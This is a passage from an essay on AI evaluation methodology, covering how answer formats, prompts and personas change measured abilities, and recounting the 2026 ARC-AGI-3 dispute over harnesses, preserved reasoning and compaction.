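Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe a test with fewer irrelevant demands as purer. A purer test is not necessarily easier. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without adding an irrelevant demand, while putting the same sums into a story also tests reading.

A simple calculation shows how such a demand can distort a comparison. Imagine a test in which every question has two options. A system knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and copes with the answer format on a share *d* of them. If the two are independent and the system guesses whenever it lacks either, then:

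score = a × d + 0.5 × (1 − a × d)

| | Knows the answer (a) | Copes with the format (d) | Score | Score if the format were no obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 58% | 90% |
| Large model | 0.9 | 0.95 | 93% | 95% |
| Model without the ability | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The format widens the gap between the small and large models from 5 points to 35. A tester who sees only the scores could easily conclude that the ability appears suddenly as models grow. The format has no effect on the model without the ability, because there is nothing for it to hide.

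### Smaller models lose more

Hu and Frank tested whether irrelevant demands lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models'. They used 13 open base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and gave them each kind of problem in two formats, one more demanding than the other.

For two kinds of reasoning problem, the demanding format was to write the answer. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. The easier format was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, the demanding format was to answer a question, such as which of two sentences is more correct. The easier format was to read the model's probabilities directly. A model that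 assigns a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs" passes that item without having to understand a question about grammar.

In all four areas, the gap between the formats tended to shrink as models grew, though the trend was not statistically significant for problems like the one about the coat. In the Pythia family, however, the gaps barely changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of OLMo 7B, taken during its training, on two of the areas and found that the less demanding format revealed the ability earlier in training.

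Part of this result may come from guessing. A model that cannot work out what the coat costs will still choose correctly between two prices about half the time, but it will almost never write "$1.50" by luck. A weak model would therefore show a large gap even if it had no hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because both formats have two options, and word prediction avoids it because there are no options. Word prediction gave clear evidence of a shrinking gap, while the grammar result only just reached significance (p = 0.046).

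A much larger study of grammar supports it. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested six model families on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. Each pair differed in one word form, such as "acts" and "act". In the seven languages with the most text online, the smallest Gemma 3 base model scored 47 percentage points higher when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities than when they asked it which sentence was correct. Guessing gives 50%, so this gap was close to the maximum. For the largest Gemma 3 base model, with 27 billion parameters, the gap was 7 points.

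In the languages with the least text, the gap was small for every size of Gemma 3 that had been further trained as a chatbot, from 3.5 points for the smallest to 4.7 for the largest. These models did poorly there even when the researchers compared probabilities, so they had little knowledge for the question format to hide. The third row of the table above shows the same pattern.

Chen and Jumelet also found a case in which asking the model worked better than comparing its probabilities. The chatbot version of the largest Gemma 4 model chose the correct sentence 82.3% of the time when asked, but its probabilities favoured the correct sentence only 76.1% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the base version. Training the model as a chatbot seems to have disturbed its probabilities more than its ability to answer questions about grammar. A tester can't assume that one format will best show what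 every system can do, so trying both is safer.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports another objection, that comparing probabilities is unfair to people because nobody can read off the probabilities in a person's head. This is reasonable when the aim is to rank models against people, since people have to answer the question and models do not. It has less force when the aim is to learn whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one study, researchers asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical and got poor results. Other researchers turned the same sentences into pairs and compared their probabilities, and language models were nearly perfect on most of the constructions.

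### Giving models the introduction that people had

Nested clauses are a traditional test of grammar because they separate a verb from its subject. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes, 2021) tested four language models on such sentences. The models were nearly perfect when the inner subject was close to its verb. When three words such as "near the cabinet" were added, they scored below chance, meaning they picked the wrong verb form more often than the right one. People did better on these longer sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models were deficient in processing structure.

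Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received none. He therefore repeated the test with the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, beginning each prompt with two or eight example sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the smaller model matched people or, on the more complex sentences, beat them. The larger model beat people on almost every structure, and both models improved considerably with eight examples. The two-example prompt still contained less information than the people's instructions.

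Chinchilla was a newer model than those in the earlier study, so the examples may not account for the whole difference. But giving the same model eight examples instead of two raised its scores, so the examples clearly mattered. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, add that the models handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people were tested on.

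Lampinen also re-examined the earlier human data and found that people seemed to do little better than chance when they first encountered the hardest sentences. Training had apparently helped them, as the examples helped the models. The original comparison is a fair example of what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

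Later studies suggest that examples solve only part of the problem. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and many models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. The models did better than people overall but still struggled. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used 360 sentences with up to six levels of nesting and 9,720 questions about their meaning. As a control, it paired each plausible sentence with an implausible one that had the same structure. A model that relies on what usually happens will understand "the mouse that the cat chased" but may misread "the cat that the mouse chased". All six models got worse as the nesting deepened, and the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew to a median of more than 25 percentage points. Both sentences in a pair had the same format, so format can't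 explain that gap.

### The same model with and without a persona

Instructions can matter even more when a test measures something that developers did not build a model to do by default. In the Turing test, for example, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Companies train chatbots to be helpful assistants, and an assistant's polite, well-informed paragraphs don't read like messages from a stranger.

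Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games with 284 participants, who were either students or paid online workers. The interrogator had five minutes to talk to both witnesses and then chose the one that seemed human. All the language models received the rules, some recent news and instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, two of the models were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

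| | Chosen as the human, without the persona | Chosen as the human, with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | not applicable |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human far more often than they picked the real person, who won only 27% of those games. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators weren't just guessing. If Jones and Bergen had tested GPT-4.5 only with the shorter prompt, they would have reported that it usually fails, even though its ability to imitate a person would have been the same.

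The shorter prompt already gave the models the right goal, so the persona mostly added advice on how a human stranger writes. Linguistic style was the most common kind of reason interrogators gave for their verdicts. The persona also instructed the models not to claim wide knowledge, and a witness not knowing something was one of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict.

Jones and Bergen consider whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, and call this "a distinction without a difference". They argue that ELIZA's success also depended on its programmers, and that developers could train a model to adopt the persona without a prompt. This is convincing if the claim is that GPT-4.5 can pass as human for five minutes when someone tells it how, which matters for fraud because a fraudster can write a prompt. The argument is less convincing as support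 for the claim that GPT-4.5 can work out for itself how to seem human. The researchers had done part of that work, and they had picked this persona because it did best among five prompts in an earlier trial.

### When a system pursues another goal

Animal researchers can't assume, as testers normally do, that the test taker is trying to get a good score. In the mirror test, they put a mark on an animal's body and watch whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself but not care about the mark. Firestone notes that studies of learning use different rewards for different subjects, such as water for rats, stickers for children and money for adults. Giving them all money would be equal treatment, but it would reveal little about how rats learn.

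In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) adopt a definition under which a model has an ability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". For a chatbot, trying has a fairly clear meaning, because instructions change which task it works on. A chatbot trained to refuse medical questions may score near zero on a test of diagnosis. That score accurately predicts what a patient would get from the chatbot, but it is weak evidence of whether the chatbot could make the diagnosis.

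The idea of trying is harder to apply to a chess engine. In a variant called losing chess, the winner is the first player to lose all their pieces. An ordinary engine would play this badly because it would keep protecting its pieces, and a tester couldn't instruct it to stop. A programmer might fix this by reversing how the engine scores positions. If that small change made the engine play well, its search was already suited to the new game and only the goal was wrong. If the programmer also had to spend weeks adding knowledge about losing chess, most of the improvement would come from the programmer's work. In either case, the altered engine is strictly a different system, so the tester should report its score as evidence about the search, without claiming that the original engine could have got the same score.

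Rewards, instructions and examples can each fix some mismatches. A reward helps only if the system can learn from it during the test. If developers use rewards to retrain the system beforehand, they may add ability as well as motivation, as with any fine-tuning before a test. An instruction helps a system that can read and follow it. Telling a chatbot to find the best chess move gives it the right goal but doesn't make it better at chess.

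Examples are useful for base models, which continue a pattern more readily than they follow an instruction. If a prompt shows three solved puzzles and then a fourth unsolved one, the model is likely to continue with the fourth puzzle's solution. But the examples can also teach the model how to solve the puzzles, and a tester who only meant to show the format may not notice.

Sometimes testers can reveal an ability by changing how they measure it, without giving the model any help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which involves predicting what a character will do after an object is moved without the character seeing it. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the correct ending, in which the character looks in the old place.

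### A missing score is not a zero

Some systems can't take a given test at all. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a program that detects pedestrians, which nobody should expect to read street signs. In the imagined reasoning test, the chess engine couldn't attempt 90 of the 100 puzzles because its script could only translate the ten about chess.

The engine scores 10% if the tester counts the 90 puzzles it didn't attempt as wrong, and 100% if the tester leaves them out. Neither figure estimates how well it would do on all 100 puzzles without the language barrier. The ten puzzles it attempted weren't a random sample, since they were the ones that suited it. The results alone establish only that its score without the barrier would be between 10% and 100%.

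Other evidence can narrow this range. Anyone who reads the engine's code can see that it only plays chess, so 10% is about right. A program that recognises patterns in shapes might leave the same 90 puzzles blank because it can't read English, although it could solve 40 of them as pictures. Scoring the blanks as zero for both programs would treat an untested ability as an absent one. A buyer who needs written puzzles answered can still reasonably use the zeros, because both programs leave those puzzles blank.

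Adding more questions doesn't help if they all share the same obstacle. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) analyses 19,535 test items, all of which require some language. For 97% of the items, the requirement is at one of the two lowest levels, but a system with no language would still have no usable score on any of them, including those that mainly test an understanding of physical objects.

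The tester can mark such results as "not tested" and report how many items each system attempted. Where possible, it is better to adapt the task. Meertens and colleagues point out that psychologists have tested many species by having them pull a string to get food, changing the task to suit each animal's body. They recommend using a range of tasks, because a single task can miss a real ability or make a trick look like one. The adapted tasks may not measure the same ability, and psychologists disagree about whether they do even for string-pulling.

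### When a failure should count

If testers can excuse every failure by blaming the format, no result could count against the claim that a system has an ability, because the model's defenders can always suggest another prompt.

Firestone answers that some failures persist after researchers remove the obstacles. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech. In the 1970s, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. His failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn language than their failure to speak, because signing removed the most obvious alternative explanation.

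Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks on such problems, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still no better than chance after a million examples. The images were simple, and people and machines had the same answer options. The researchers concluded that networks that pass information only forwards have a fundamental weakness at this task.

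Funke, Borowski and colleagues soon challenged that conclusion in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), which found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. So even a carefully checked failure can turn out to have another explanation. Claims of ability can still be refuted, because a failure counts against the ability to the extent that researchers have ruled out the known obstacles. Anyone who still wants to blame the test should name an obstacle and remove it. If the system still fails, the evidence against the ability becomes stronger.

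As with the chess engine's longer harness, whether something is an obstacle or part of the ability can depend on how the tester defines the ability. In one kind of analogy problem, ABC changes to ABD and the test taker has to change IJK in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about language models that did well on such problems but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, so that the letter after M might be R. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the new version requires counting positions, which the models could not do reliably without a programming tool.

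People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. The tool is fair if "reasoning by analogy" means only seeing that both changes move the last letter one place along, because counting is then just an obstacle. If the term also covers carrying out the change in an unfamiliar alphabet, the tool does part of the reasoning being tested.

### Removing an obstacle or supplying the answer

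Help can accidentally give away the answer. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the questioner's posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number, and the horse stopped in response. Hans couldn't find the answer when the questioner didn't know it.

Help is likely to have removed an obstacle, and no more, if it meets four conditions:

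- The tester can describe the ability without mentioning the obstacle. Knowing that a verb agrees with its subject has nothing to do with replying "1" or "2".
- The help is the same for every item, and whoever gives it doesn't know the answers. This would have exposed Clever Hans at once.
- The same help does little for a system that is known to lack the ability.
- The improvement extends to items that the help doesn't explain, such as harder ones.

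Extra time to work usually passes all four. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations as many times as the researchers choose. In one example, the model had to fill in a missing word in a sentence about glow sticks in jars, where larger jars were needed because the missing item was "too big". With a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The number of repetitions contains no hint about glow sticks. Lampinen's examples also do fairly well, since two sentences can hardly teach English grammar and the models coped with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A tester could check further by using examples with the same format but no nested clauses.

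The second condition isn't enough alone, because one general instruction can contain the solution to every item. For example, "Make the verb agree with the noun that begins the sentence" is the same for all sentences and reveals no particular answer, but it would give the system much of the grammar that some tests are meant to measure. The GPT-4.5 persona was also the same in every game. It meets the first condition if the test is meant to measure the ability to play a human character, but not if the test is also meant to measure knowledge of how people write to strangers.

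The tester should also use different items to choose the help than to calculate the final score. Otherwise, trying many prompts can make luck look like ability. If a system guesses on 20 questions with two options each, it will get about 10 right. If the tester tries 20 different prompts and the guesses are independent each time, the best prompt will get about 14 right on average, or 70%. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by choosing the persona in an earlier trial and then testing it in new games.

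When help does some of both, the tester can report the scores with and without it and attribute the higher one to the system and the help together. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test when given a page of advice, but did not do so reliably when given only the goal and the rules. Reporting both scores would also make ARC-AGI-3 results easier to interpret, since the same model scores differently in different harnesses.

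## The ARC-AGI-3 dispute over software placed around the model

In 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how much software, called a harness, a tester should put around a model. ARC Prize had built ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, to measure how well AI systems learn something unfamiliar. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, and OpenAI blamed much of the failure on ARC Prize's harness, which threw away the model's reasoning after every move. A few weeks later, ARC Prize tested the newer GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same hidden games, and it scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

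### Games without instructions

ARC Prize describes the games in its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game is a series of levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

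In a simple invented game, the player presses a key to slide a block, and the level ends when the block fits into a gap in a wall. Passing over one floor tile rotates the block. A player who hasn't noticed this will keep reaching the gap with the block the wrong way round.

As with the earlier ARC puzzles, the designers tried to rely only on Core Knowledge, so they left out pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games different from each other, they checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also wanted random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, though they accepted some lucky wins on the tutorial levels.

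ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 secret. It tests commercial models on 55 of the secret games, called the semi-private set, and reserves the other 55 for its contest. The "hidden games" below are the semi-private set.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

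### Scoring by the number of moves

A player who tries every key in every position may eventually win without understanding anything. In a trial contest in the summer of 2025, the two best entries worked rather like this, exploring as many moves as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination. ARC Prize discourages the approach by comparing the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number a person took:

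level score = (human baseline / system's actions)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. If four or five people finished, it is the third-lowest number. The ratio of the baseline to the system's actions is squared, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. Each level's weight is its position in the game, so later levels count for more.

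Suppose an agent finishes three levels of a five-level game in 20, 20 and 60 actions, and the human baselines for those levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | – | not finished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | – | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

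The game score is (0.25 + 2 + 0.75)/15 = 20%. Matching the baseline on all three levels would have raised it to only 6/15, or 40%, because the two unfinished levels account for most of the weight. The final score is the average over all games. A system can also earn a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline on a level.

Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

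People can solve every game, as ARC Prize says, but a typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Someone who finishes every level but takes 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline gets about 51%, and people who give up halfway miss the later levels, which carry the most weight. When the test came out in March 2026, the best general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the hidden games.

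### Why ARC Prize excluded prepared systems

ARC Prize wanted its official leaderboard to reflect general ability, so it tried to discount any preparation for the games. It compared the ideal test taker to a person who walks into the test centre knowing nothing about the games.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes two kinds of preparation that would spoil the test. First, developers can prepare a system for particular public games. To show how easy that is, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. ARC Prize therefore refused to put anyone's public score on the official leaderboard. Second, developers can prepare a system for this type of game by training it on thousands of imitations or by writing useful strategies into its harness. The score would then partly measure the intelligence of whoever wrote the strategies.

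ARC Prize gave the models no tools and gave each one the same few lines of instructions, which said that it was playing a game and should try to win. ARC Prize called this testing without a harness, but the program that sent the model each grid and controlled how much of the history to include was also a harness, though a very simple one. Researchers who built more elaborate harnesses could report their results on a separate community leaderboard.

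ARC Prize supported the policy with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

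ARC Prize drew two conclusions. The first, which seems right, was that models could read the grids and enter moves well enough, since Opus 4.6 had played TR87 almost perfectly in the same format. The second was that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. The example is poor evidence for this, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. The 97.1% score on TR87 suggests that the harness did help on at least one new game, though BP35 shows that it didn't help on every new game. It is also unclear whether the harness or the model failed on BP35, since a searchable record of past moves is little use to a model that has not understood any of them.

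The paper also predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up built into the models. For example, people outside OpenAI first prompted GPT-3 to reason step by step before answering, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do it. If this happens often, some of what counts as part of the harness today will be part of the model next year.

### OpenAI's two settings

At first, testers blamed the models for the low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays of games played by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% on the hidden games, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the review had found three kinds of reasoning error that explained the scores. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called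 that score "scandalous" for a model so good at other things.

OpenAI was puzzled as well, since Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol writes private reasoning before each move, and the official harness deleted it as soon as Sol had moved. On the next turn Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. In the invented game, if Sol worked out on move 12 that the tile turns the block, it would have to work this out again on move 13 unless it had written it down.

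The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids. Level 6 of vc33 takes a person about 50 moves, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI replaced both features with settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which, according to the leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first.

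OpenAI stood to gain from this result, and anyone could have practised on the public games. However, the same model played the same games both times, so practice alone can't easily explain the difference. Extra computation can't explain it either, because Sol used less when it scored higher. The experiment's main weakness is that OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings.

The result also raises doubt about the earlier replays, because a model that never understood a rule may make the same wrong move as one that understood it and then lost its reasoning. OpenAI re-examined only Sol. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 may have made real reasoning errors, but replays made with the old harness cannot show whether they did.

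The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison is invalid because Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the hidden ones, and nobody can convert one kind of score into the other. The April paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder. With the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games than on the hidden ones.

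ARC Prize first replied that it used the same setup for everyone, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder reports that Chollet then accepted general settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use, but ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. Companies would then be using different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he could accept this if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

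### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tried both approaches when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI are preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the hidden games at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

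| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When the effort level is the same, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the differences within the adapter column probably mean nothing.

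More reasoning helped Astra a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a level takes 50 moves and every move depends on the same rule. A model that has to work out the rule again on each move, and gets it right 98% of the time, will get through all 50 moves without a lapse only about 36% of the time. If extra reasoning raises its reliability to 99%, that figure rises to about 60%. A model that works out the rule once and remembers it succeeds 98% or 99% of the time, so extra reasoning makes little difference. A lapse wouldn't necessarily lose the level, but it would use extra moves and therefore money, which fits with the Standard runs being more expensive at lower effort.

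Another result fits this explanation less well. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. If that setting really switches off private reasoning, there was none to preserve, and the high score must have come from something else, perhaps compaction or thoughts that Astra wrote in its visible replies. Preserved reasoning may matter less than OpenAI's July account implied, at least for Astra.

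OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW's first article, as TNW later admitted. Both scores are from the hidden games, but Sol used the Standard harness and Astra used the adapter.

| | Reasoning discarded or reduced to notes | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
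| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The fair comparison on the hidden games is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in two months. Without a score for the empty cell, we can't tell how much of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the new model and how much came from memory. Even with that score, the two effects might not simply add up, because memory helps a model more when it has worked out something worth remembering.

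For the same reason, TNW's headline is misleading. The adapter contains no knowledge of how to play the games. When OpenAI tested Sol with similar features on the public set, it scored only 38.3%, so a much better model was probably needed too. TNW's point that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system is better supported. TNW adds that OpenAI hid nothing, since any developer can use the adapter's features.

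ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately and labels them. It also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra had human-level general intelligence, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and always have a definite goal.

Later models have added very little to the range of games that companies can claim to have mastered, since there was hardly any room left. ARC Prize lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The test still separates weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%. Faisal also gives some of the leaders' scores with the Standard harness.

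| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score, since its Standard score is 81.2%. If so, the ranking depends on the harness. Fable leads by 11 points when the models have only their notes, but GPT-6.2 leads by about two points when each model uses its own company's memory features.

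Even a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves a lot unmeasured. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Whether memory belongs to the system or the test

Suppose fifty people play one game in relay. Each reads the list of past moves and any short notes from earlier players, makes one move and leaves. The team would probably need many more moves than one person playing alone, because every newcomer has to work out the game again. The extra moves would not show that people are bad at learning games.

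The official harness put Sol in a similar position, but the people who set the baseline played whole games and remembered what they had been thinking. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems exactly the same testing procedure. On that principle, a system should keep its memory during a game, as the people did.

There is still a case for the Standard harness. It gives every model the same minimal support, and a model that loses its reasoning can make up for this by writing good notes. Deciding what to write down is a useful ability, and models seem to differ in it. Provider features are also harder to inspect. Outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning, and a company could tune its compaction to suit this kind of game. ARC Prize reduces that risk, but doesn't eliminate it, by testing only commercial services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that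 such companies have to build for many kinds of customer.

Treating every model the same also doesn't make the Standard harness neutral. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still available, so they have little need to repeat it in their notes. A company that trained its models to put more of their thinking in visible replies would have an advantage with this harness, even if its models were no better at learning games. Fable's lead with the Standard harness could come from such training or from greater ability, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

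ARC Prize's original boundary was also somewhat arbitrary. Anything that happened behind a model's API, the interface other programs use to reach the model, was allowed, including tools that no outsider could see. OpenAI's servers restore the earlier reasoning when a program sends them the identifier of the previous reply. If they did this automatically, it would have counted as part of the model under the April rules, even though having to send an identifier has no bearing on the system's ability to learn a game.

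The adapter score is better evidence for the claim that a system can learn unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as people. Losing one's own reasoning after every move is irrelevant to that claim, because people don't consider coping with such a loss part of learning a game. The Standard score is better evidence of how well a model copes with minimal support, which matters to a developer whose software will provide no more than that. Ranking models by ability needs more care, because one harness rewards a certain way of taking notes and the other includes each company's work on memory.

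### Telling memory support from help with the games

Chollet's rule depends on where a feature came from. That is a sensible first check, and OpenAI's settings pass it because the company already used them in ChatGPT and its programming software. But a feature's origin is only evidence of what it does. A company might adjust a general feature after seeing the games, or a team might invent a generally useful kind of memory while trying to win the contest. The Duke harness may be an example of the second. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, one of its authors, and colleagues won the 2026 prize for the best paper with a method that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

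Testers can learn more about how general a harness is by freezing it and measuring its benefit on games its builders haven't seen. If it adds 50 points on the three games they used and 45 on the other 22, it is general at least within this type of game. If it adds 50 and 5, most of the help was specific to the three games. ARC Prize's experiment had the right design, but two games chosen for their extreme results can't show the average benefit. The comparison should then extend to long tasks without grids, such as finding a fault in a large program, where advice about keys and colours would be useless but memory would still help.

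OpenAI's evidence from other games is suggestive but weaker. Sol finished Pokémon FireRed and won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ends. It used other harnesses for both, so these results show that Sol can play long games but not what the two settings contributed.

A tester can also vary what the harness keeps. One run could preserve only the model's reasoning, another could add only compaction, and a third could use both. As a further control, the harness could give the model reasoning preserved from a different game. If the score rose almost as much as it did with reasoning from the same game, most of the benefit would have to come from something other than what the model had learned about that game, such as general advice in the text.

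Testing weak models serves the same purpose. A harness that contains the solutions will raise almost any model's score, and ARC Prize's replay program is the extreme case because it needs no model. A harness that provides only memory should do little for a model that can't work out the rules. Testing a range of models with each harness would show whether the benefit depends on the model's own ability.

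ARC Prize could reduce the problem of companies using different settings by giving every model the same searchable log. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, uses such a log to record bad moves so that the agent can adjust. Strands Agents cites research in which agents with an external log scored about as well on ARC-AGI-3 as agents in specialised harnesses, while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. This suggests that much of what the specialised harnesses provided was memory. But a model needs tools to search a log, and ARC Prize leaves tools off by default. A shared log would also favour models that are better at writing searches.

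The contest entry that Frieder describes shows why testers should examine the model as well as the harness. Its agents kept notes in files that survived when the model's working text filled up, so the files are a general kind of memory. But in one submission the team also switched to specially trained weights after six hours of play. To measure the files' contribution, a tester would have to run the original weights with and without them.

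## Whether equal scores mean equal ability in different kinds of system

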